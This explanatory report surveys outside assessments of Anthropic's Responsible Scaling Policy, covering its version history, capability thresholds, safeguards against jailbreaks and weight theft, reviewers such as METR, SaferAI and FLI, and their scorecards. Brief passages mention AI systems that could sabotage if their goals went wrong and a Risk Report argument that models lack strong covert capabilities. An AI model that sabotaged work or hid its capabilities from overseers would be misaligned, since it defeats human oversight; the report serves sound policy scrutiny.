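# External critiques and assessments of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

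## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy say, and who assesses it?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, by which the company means harms on the scale of a threat to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the policy to decide which dangers to test for, which safeguards to build and when a model is safe enough to release. It published the first version in September 2023 and was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks.

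Anthropic writes the policy, and its staff draft the risk assessments. Its chief executive and one other officer decide whether those assessments are good enough. GovAI observes that the system relies largely on self-reporting, even after the latest rewrite of the policy.

### Thresholds and safety levels in the early versions

In the first versions of the policy, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which the model would become dangerous. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

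A model crosses the biological weapons threshold, for example, if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic, which now labels this threshold CB-1, had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards if a model crossed it or if the company could not make a good case that the model was still well short of it.

Those safeguards cover deployment and security. The deployment safeguards are meant to stop users from getting the dangerous help. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers: access controls, classifiers (separate models that screen questions and answers as they pass), slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for spotting and patching jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. The security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the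 model, because a thief who had them could run the model without any safeguards. The security plans included requiring several people to authorise access and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Under that wording, Anthropic would have to stop if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals were doing. The company dropped this unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.

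The meaning of "ASL" has changed, which can confuse readers of older commentary. In 2023 the term applied to both models and safeguards, so people spoke of "an ASL-3 model". From v2.0 it meant only the safeguards. Since v3.0 Anthropic has used the levels to describe protections it already has in place. It no longer lists controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
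|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| v2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separate capability thresholds and required safeguards |
| v2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| v2.2 | 14 May 2025 | New definition of the insiders outside ASL-3 security |
| v3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| v3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded threshold for automated research |
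| v3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| v3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
| v3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; new scope for Risk Reports |

### The structure under version 3.4

Anthropic explains the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever other developers do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It states that it cannot commit to following the second list alone.

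The two lists appear side by side in a table with four thresholds. Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 is for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage if their goals went wrong. The fourth covers automated research and development.

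The gap between the lists is clearest at CB-2. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even a well-resourced group could not reliably jailbreak the model or misuse stolen weights. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has defined for model weights. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses, plus policy recommendations on early detection. The gap is much smaller at CB-1, where the company expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the industry but does not guarantee that it will.

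Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective gain is 9-fold, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). The baseline must be the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

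On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had determined this threshold to be met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, quotes the filing and compares it with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before. In the card, which reports the model's test results and safety findings, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model had not crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true. The difference matters because, under v3.4, the duty to seek outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report depends on whether the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

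Anthropic tracks its plans through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal from February 2026 was to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result, so a sceptic will want to see the data. Still, the goal had a date and a test attached, so outsiders could at least have noticed if Anthropic had missed it.

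Risk Reports come out every three to six months. A system card covers a single release, while a Risk Report covers the overall danger from all the models in scope, the protections in place, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, the section on misaligned models is one long argument with eight numbered claims (the first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities), a list of limitations and, at the end, Claude's own review of the assessment. The public gets a redacted version.

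A Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy and, with the chief executive, approves each Risk Report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body that elects part of the board, must also approve the report. At least 200 employees see each report unredacted. Staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review doesn't assess whether its decisions were good.

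An appendix adds some competitor-contingent commitments, under which Anthropic would delay development if, for example, it had a clear lead over everyone else.

### Who assesses it, and what they can see

Outsiders who assess the RSP have had very different levels of access to information, which helps explain much of their disagreement.

Some assessors work only from the policy's text. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, does much of its work this way, as does GovAI. Anyone can repeat this kind of assessment. A close reader can find a vague threshold or a promise that has disappeared between versions, but cannot tell from the text whether Anthropic follows the policy.

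The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, assesses several developers in its AI Safety Index. It gathers public evidence about them, sends them a survey, and asks a panel of experts to grade them. FLI also campaigns, and in 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In November 2026 it published another statement, condemning Anthropic for a "reckless race to recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI. That statement is one of the sources for Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. FLI's campaigning means it starts from the view that no company should be building what Anthropic is trying to build. But it also has a tie to Anthropic,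 because Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, led an early investment round in the company. Its grades may still be right despite that view and that tie.

Testers work directly with the models. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models from several developers, often before release, and relies on the developers' cooperation for access. Anthropic also brings in specialists such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Testing can show that a safeguard fails, which reading alone cannot, but it reveals much less about how the company makes its decisions.

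The main reviewer of unpublished material is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that since October 2026 six METR staff have had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is on the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

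Even top-tier assessments can be heavily redacted. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the public has to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

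METR's history and social ties raise questions about its independence. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that its founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and that it grew out of ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. In 2023 Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the idea that inspired the RSP, so METR is to some degree assessing its own work. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes that disclosure and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that METR has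 too few staff and only powers that Anthropic could take back.

The last point seems right. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Anthropic partly addresses personal ties. For formal reviews under v3.4, it rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence among the requirements for an evaluator and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Friendship and a shared building are still allowed. In a field this small, it would be hard to find qualified people without either, but these ties are worth keeping in mind when METR and Anthropic agree.

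### Its legal position

Anthropic (2026) called the RSP "the voluntary framework we use" when it announced version 3.0. The board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic keeps a separate document for this law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in the RSP breaches that framework only if the promise also appears there.

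Anthropic's stated reasons are that it wants to keep the RSP focused on the risks it ranks highest, and that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently. The statute does set a much lower threshold, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Critics suspect a more self-serving motive. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, says the compliance document is weaker than the RSP and objects that it has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. The blogger thezvi reproduces Calvin's list of charges in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has shown it will write one version for the law and another "for real".

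Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic already does versions of all of these voluntarily, but under such a law it could not drop them by revising its own policy.

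## How was the first version received in 2023 and early 2024?

In the autumn of 2023, people who feared catastrophic risks from AI argued over the first version of the RSP (v1.0), a voluntary policy that hardly any of them thought was enough. Its defenders called it a good first step towards regulation, while its critics worried that governments would mistake it for a complete solution and so fail to pass laws. Much of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many AI safety researchers write.

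### The defenders and their ties to Anthropic

A week after v1.0, METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It hoped they would appeal both to people who wanted an immediate halt and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found abilities that the developer's protections couldn't handle. But METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be too weak to contain the risks.

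METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano called v1.0 a significant step in the right direction. He liked that it named specific test results that would trigger ASL-3 and required Anthropic to define ASL-4, with the board's approval, before scaling past ASL-3. But he thought the tests were extremely rough, and he wanted independent oversight of policy changes, which needed only publication and the board's approval.

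Christiano also estimated that a very good RSP could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. In the comments under his post, one reader called that figure "wild", because a pause of a few years would achieve little if making AI safe proved very hard. Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination and a good deal of political will, though significantly less than an immediate global moratorium would need. The reader then revised their estimate slightly, to a reduction of about 1.25 times. A 10% risk would fall to 1% by Christiano's estimate and to 8% by the reader's. Neither estimate applies to v1.0, which was one company's promise and, in Christiano's view, far from ideal. Christiano also conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible".

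Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had been helping to get companies to adopt these policies. He opened *We're Not Ready* (2023) by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced AI soon and carried on much as they were. He wrote that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause AI development and production of the most useful chips.

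He supported RSPs because he doubted that a coalition for such a pause existed and thought a partial pause might backfire. If a ban covered large training runs but not chip production or work on better algorithms, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought far more people might agree that some conditions would justify a pause, and that governments could tighten those conditions later.

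Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He then described one way things could go well, though he did not claim it was the likely one. In this scenario, companies adopt RSPs, governments turn them into binding law, and researchers learn to understand models well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions. Any company whose model could seize power would then have to pass a test of that understanding or stop scaling.

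ARC Evals also contributed to the policy. In the discussion of Christiano's post, a commenter who appears to be Beth Barnes, ARC Evals' founder, said "we helped draft" the method for drawing out a model's abilities. Testers would count a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and would spend about $1,000 of computing on each task. The same commenter said she would not have scaled up the systems of the time at all if it had been her decision.

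All four defences came from people who had helped to write, design or promote the policy, and three also had personal ties to Anthropic. That is a good reason to discount their praise. Their admissions deserve more weight, because Karnofsky's wish for a global pause and Christiano's statement that a competent state would regulate immediately did not help Anthropic.

### The critics

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) was the most detailed criticism. Siméon Campos, who later rated Anthropic's policy through SaferAI, wrote it. He had been studying nuclear safety and working in AI standards bodies, so he had some stake in the alternative he recommended. He thanked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark for comments on the draft.

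Campos mainly complained that the RSP never stated how much risk was acceptable. In ordinary risk management, a company sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, lists everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk and keeps working until the total is under the limit. Anthropic had gone straight to testing for certain abilities. For example, it judged a model at ASL-3 "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and that if it did happen, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

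He also saw no systematic search for dangers that Anthropic hadn't thought of. He noted that the failures at Chernobyl and Fukushima had surprised the engineers.

Campos's third objection was to what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a developer might carry on scaling if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. Campos thought this clause voided the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. Anthropic's version was narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. Campos was glad of that, but he disliked METR offering the broader version to everyone.

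His figures for the danger itself are much weaker, because they come from an informal poll of some forecasters and safety researchers he knew. He asked them for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported several answers above 1% and as high as 5%. He also proposed a better method, in which an independent body would pick a panel to estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that particular states would steal such a model.

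Akash Wasil, commenting on Hubinger's post, was more worried about the publicity than the policy. He thought Anthropic was right to admit that it might have to break its own rules if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe, but he was disappointed that Anthropic, ARC Evals and Hubinger had all been too optimistic in their public statements. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a published dialogue, one participant called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU" on the most important questions. This description was fair because v1.0 left the binding requirements for ASL-4 to be written later.

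Others rejected the whole approach. A commenter under Christiano's post wrote that RSPs create a perception of safety, help companies capture their regulators, and rest on the assumption that further scaling can be made safe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, reviewed several companies' policies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). According to an automated summary of that essay, he wanted AI progress to halt until someone had dealt with the risks, but he rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies above the others he reviewed.

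METR responded quickly to the fear that RSPs would displace a pause or regulation. On 26 October 2023, a month after its original post, it added a passage saying that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, and explained that readers had worried it would seem to think otherwise. Karnofsky replied to the same fear that if the public wanted strict rules, governments would treat the industry's standards as a minimum, and if it didn't, standards that included a conditional pause would be better than nothing.

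That argument depends on how much time governments have to legislate. Campos thought dangerous systems would arrive before governments could revise a weak first law. One commenter on his post already accepted that current RSPs were insufficient, and complained that he had devoted nearly all of the post to showing this and very little to whether adopting RSPs would make better laws easier or harder to pass. The commenter expected AI's growing economic importance to keep giving governments chances to legislate. Neither side had much evidence for its view of the politics.

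### The review around the Bletchley summit

Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling". On 27 October it published their answers and its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists 42 practices across the nine areas.

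Within days, a group led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic at the University of Cambridge, used its own expert judgment to assess how well six companies' published policies matched the government's 42 best practices. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, found that the companies were not meeting these practices, and that Anthropic did best of the six on responsible capability scaling.

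This rapid review covered only what companies had written, so it couldn't show what they did. The timing also put the companies at a disadvantage. In *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, Anthropic notes that it had already answered in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the detailed guidance came out. A practice missing from that letter may be one that Anthropic followed but hadn't thought to mention. Anthropic's good result on scaling is also not very surprising, since it had published a policy on that subject a few weeks earlier and most of the other companies hadn't.

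### The March 2024 comparison with UK guidance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked at the RSP alone and in more detail. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) assessed it against the practices they considered most important among the 27 in the government's advice on responsible scaling.

Four researchers each picked six practices that they thought any RSP must include to substantially reduce catastrophic risk. After discussing their differences, they kept every practice that at least two of them thought essential. They merged the resulting eight into seven and gave no scores.

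| Practice | What they liked in v1.0 | What they found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Tests of present abilities plus forecasts of future ones | Tests may understate what a model can do |
| Monitoring | Tests every three months and after each fourfold rise in computing power | Only automated detection after release |
| Setting risk thresholds | Safety levels tied to dangerous abilities | Wording too vague to verify |
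| Going ahead only with safeguards | Targets for reducing risk as well as steps to follow | Little detail on measures against misuse |
| Informing governments | Consultation in an extreme emergency | No duty to report in any other case |
| Preparing to pause | A promise to plan for a pause in advance | No process for coordinating with rivals |
| Outside verification | Outside experts help design misuse tests | No external audits until ASL-4 |

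Anderson-Samways and colleagues called the policy "a compelling and brave first step" and urged other companies to copy its promise to pause. They worried that small changes in testing method can reveal abilities that a first attempt misses. One study they cited found that a language model did better when the user offered it a $300,000 tip. They also wanted outside auditors to check individual test results from ASL-3 onwards.

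The researchers chose the seven practices, so the comparison partly reflects their view of what matters. It doesn't cover how Anthropic did on the other 20 or so. But they explained why they picked each of the seven and quoted the policy's wording, so a reader who disagrees can check the comparison.

### The proposal to measure absolute risk

Their most ambitious recommendation was to define the safety levels by the absolute amount of risk a model adds. In v1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. A tentative ASL-4 threshold applied once AI had become the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The ASL-4 threshold is relative, because it compares the risk from AI with the risk from everything else.

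Anderson-Samways and colleagues disliked relative thresholds because the baseline risk can change. They cited an estimate that, without AI, the annual chance of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1%. On their reading, AI would have to add another 1% a year before it became the primary source of that risk. If other advances in biotechnology raised the baseline to 10%, AI could add 10% before anyone had to act. Estimates of the baseline also vary, so an unscrupulous company could pick a high one to allow its AI to add more risk.

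They suggested borrowing limits from other dangerous industries. A survey they relied on found that the maximum chance regulators would tolerate of an accident killing at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. A company would choose a figure in that range as its ASL-4 threshold and set its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. Their example of an absolute threshold was a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI.

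Now suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a model crosses that line. If the ordinary risk is 1% a year, the model would have to raise it to 1.01%. The average wait between catastrophes would fall from 100 years to about 99, which no historical record could detect. The evaluator would have to build the figure up from parts, roughly like this:

added risk per year = N × u × d

N is the number of groups per year that would seriously try to make a weapon with the model's help, u is how much the model raises each group's chance of success, and d is the chance that a successful weapon kills at least 1,000 people.

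To use invented numbers, if two groups a year would try, the model raises each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, and one successful weapon in ten kills that many people, the added risk is 2 × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or exactly 0.01 percentage points. If there are actually 20 groups, the risk is ten times the threshold. Intelligence agencies might have some idea of the number of groups, but an AI company has very little.

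Only u can be measured by experiment, and even that is difficult. With the same invented values for N and d, an ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than the ASL-4 one would require the evaluator to rule out an increase of one in 200,000 in the chance of success per attempt. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that would take about 600,000 model-assisted attempts without a success. The ASL-4 threshold would take about 6,000, and both numbers are far too large for a practical trial.

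The thresholds also apply to the risk before safeguards, so the evaluator must imagine releasing the model without any. The phrase "would not have been possible" excludes cases where AI makes an already possible attack more likely, though the formula above includes them and they may be most of the danger.

The result would therefore be a structured guess. Campos responded that nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when too few accidents had happened to learn from, and the US regulator still came to require reactor designs with no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years. But engineers can test pumps and valves one at a time, and no equivalent test exists for how many people want to cause a pandemic.

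I think the proposal improves on the word "substantial", because outsiders could see each assumption and argue with it. It would also stop a company from justifying more added risk by claiming that the ordinary risk is high. But the threshold still couldn't be verified, which was the original complaint. Another problem is that the highest tolerance in the range is a million times the lowest. Anderson-Samways and colleagues called their figures tentative, suggested using qualitative thresholds alongside them, and wanted a government or industry body to set the final standard.

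### Which predictions can now be checked?

METR made the clearest forecasts. It expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and outsiders to then compare and criticise the policies. Both happened, if the policies can fairly be called "reasonably strong". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, and the Bletchley and IAPS reviews were early examples of the comparisons.

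It also expected the criticism to produce better policies, and this expectation has held up less well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025), expert reviewers found that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and independent oversight. Campos and IAPS had asked for measurable thresholds, and Christiano and IAPS had asked for forms of independent oversight. Campos had also challenged anyone to show him an industry that substantially raised its voluntary standards within five years. The five years run until late 2028, but Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 supports his scepticism.

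Hubinger's hope that RSPs would work as pauses has fared badly for the same reason. At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back at his post thought the plan looked worse, partly because Anthropic had still not written its ASL-4 requirements. Hubinger, by then head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, later answered a similar charge by pointing out that the policy did specify ASL-4 thresholds and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against them. He was right about the thresholds, but they were only about half of what Anthropic had promised. The other half was the safeguards to go with them, and since v3.0 Anthropic has stopped listing controls for future levels in advance.

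Christiano had estimated a well over 90% chance that the ASL-3 trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe. His claim held, since no such catastrophe had happened when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, but few of his critics would have disputed it.

Both camps can claim to have been partly right about regulation. The defenders expected voluntary policies to prepare the way for law, and California has since passed SB 53. Campos expected companies to push for a weak law and policymakers to accept it, and SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks. The strongest fear, that RSPs would prevent legislation altogether, was wrong. It is much harder to say whether RSPs made the law weaker or stronger, because nobody can observe what California would have passed if Anthropic had never published its policy.

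## How do the graded scorecards work, and how has Anthropic scored?

Anderson-Samways and colleagues reviewed the RSP in March 2024 without grading it. Later that year, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began publishing grades for AI companies. Anthropic came first in SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 ratings and in all four editions of FLI's AI Safety Index. Its marks were still low. SaferAI gave v2.2 of the policy 34%, and FLI gave Anthropic a C+ in July 2026.

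SaferAI scores the text of a company's policy against a long list of things a good policy would contain, whereas FLI asks a panel of experts to grade the whole company. Only about a sixth of FLI's total depends directly on the policy.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

The fullest account of SaferAI's method comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised to publish one around the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four dimensions:

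- Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it was close to the limit.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and what the public gets to see.

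Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how much they thought each one mattered.

One criterion is whether the company has stated its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is prepared to accept, for every danger it covers. A description of an unacceptable scenario would count, so the company can score well without giving a number. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, a bare acknowledgement 10%, a partial answer 25%, and a moderate one with important gaps 50%. The higher scores are 75%, 90%, and 100% for an exemplary answer. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

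One SaferAI researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. For each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, the researchers published the score, the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. This makes the ratings unusually easy to challenge, because a reader who thinks Anthropic deserved 50% on a criterion can look up why it got 25%.

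| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% |

Anthropic's total of 34.25% is the unweighted average of its scores on the four dimensions (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). This is almost twice the median, and no reasonable change to the weights would close that gap. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

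Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI overall, mainly because of governance, although OpenAI did better on two of the four dimensions. If governance counted for 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest split equally among the other three dimensions, the two companies would tie.

A single judgment could also reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published an indicator sheet that gives the weights for part of what appears to be the same scoring scheme. One criterion is whether a company covers the risks that researchers have already described. It counts for half of the marks for known risks, which make up 40% of risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion is therefore worth 5% of the total score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Moving a company from 25% to 50% on it would add 1.25 points to the company's total, which is more than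 Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between those two marks "is not always sharp".

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, so a score of 34% does not mean failing a standard that others have met. They note that AI companies are just starting work that other industries have been doing for decades. But they think the comparison with those industries is fair, since regulators and investors may expect these frameworks to give the same kind of assurance.

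SaferAI has its own stake in the result. Siméon Campos, its founder and a co-author, complained in 2023 that v1.0 of the RSP did not specify how much risk was acceptable. The 65 criteria come from a framework that he and others later proposed, and a quarter of the marks now go to the dimension that includes this question. Anthropic had still not stated a limit in the form he wanted, so it was unlikely to score well there. A footnote to the results discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Neither fact shows that any particular score is wrong, and outsiders can check the scores because the reasoning is published.

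### Changes in SaferAI's ratings since 2024

In October 2024, SaferAI published its first ratings, which TIME reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI graded six companies from 0 to 5 on their efforts to find flaws in their models, their analysis of possible threats and their plans to reduce the risks. xAI scored 0, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak". Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI classed as "moderate". Within weeks, SaferAI cut Anthropic's score to 1.9 because it thought v2.0 of the RSP was vaguer than the previous version.

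In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentages and gave Anthropic 35%. The score was later 34%. Anthropic published no new version of the policy between May 2025 and February 2026, so the change probably reflects some re-marking.

Put on one scale, the four results look like a steady decline:

| Rating | Original score | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, first rating | 2.2 out of 5 | 44% |
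| October 2024, after v2.0 | 1.9 out of 5 | 38% |
| July 2025 | 35% | 35% |
| Stelling and colleagues, v2.2 | 34% | 34% |

Only the first drop clearly reflects a change in the policy. Between 2024 and 2025, SaferAI went from rating everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers, to rating only its framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company's research may describe something it did once, while a framework commits it to continue, and that counting every document favours large companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons, but Anthropic publishes a lot, so the change may well have lowered its score without the policy getting any worse.

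Google DeepMind made a similar complaint about its own result. It had scored twice as high as Meta in the October 2024 ratings, but Meta overtook it in July 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), DeepMind replied that SaferAI had not taken all of its safety work into account. SaferAI had deliberately left some of that work out.

Scores depend even more on the criteria used than on which documents are assessed. In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues compared companies with the UK government's list of good practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI later gave them 34% and 18%, though neither company had become much less careful in the meantime. The government's list described what it hoped AI companies would do next, whereas SaferAI's criteria describe what a nuclear operator would be expected to have in place already. Both assessments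 put Anthropic well ahead of Amazon, which is more informative than the percentages themselves.

All of these scores are also partly out of date. Anthropic released v3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, after Stelling and colleagues had finished their assessment. Their 34% score therefore applies to an earlier version, which still contained the unilateral pause commitment and had no Risk Reports. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to FLI.

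### How FLI's panel grades a company

For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gathered public information on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each a 35-question survey. Anthropic and four others replied. The institute's staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, and gave it to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

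Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. FLI converted the letters to points on the US GPA scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, with a plus or minus changing the grade by about a third of a point. It averaged the reviewers' points within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score.

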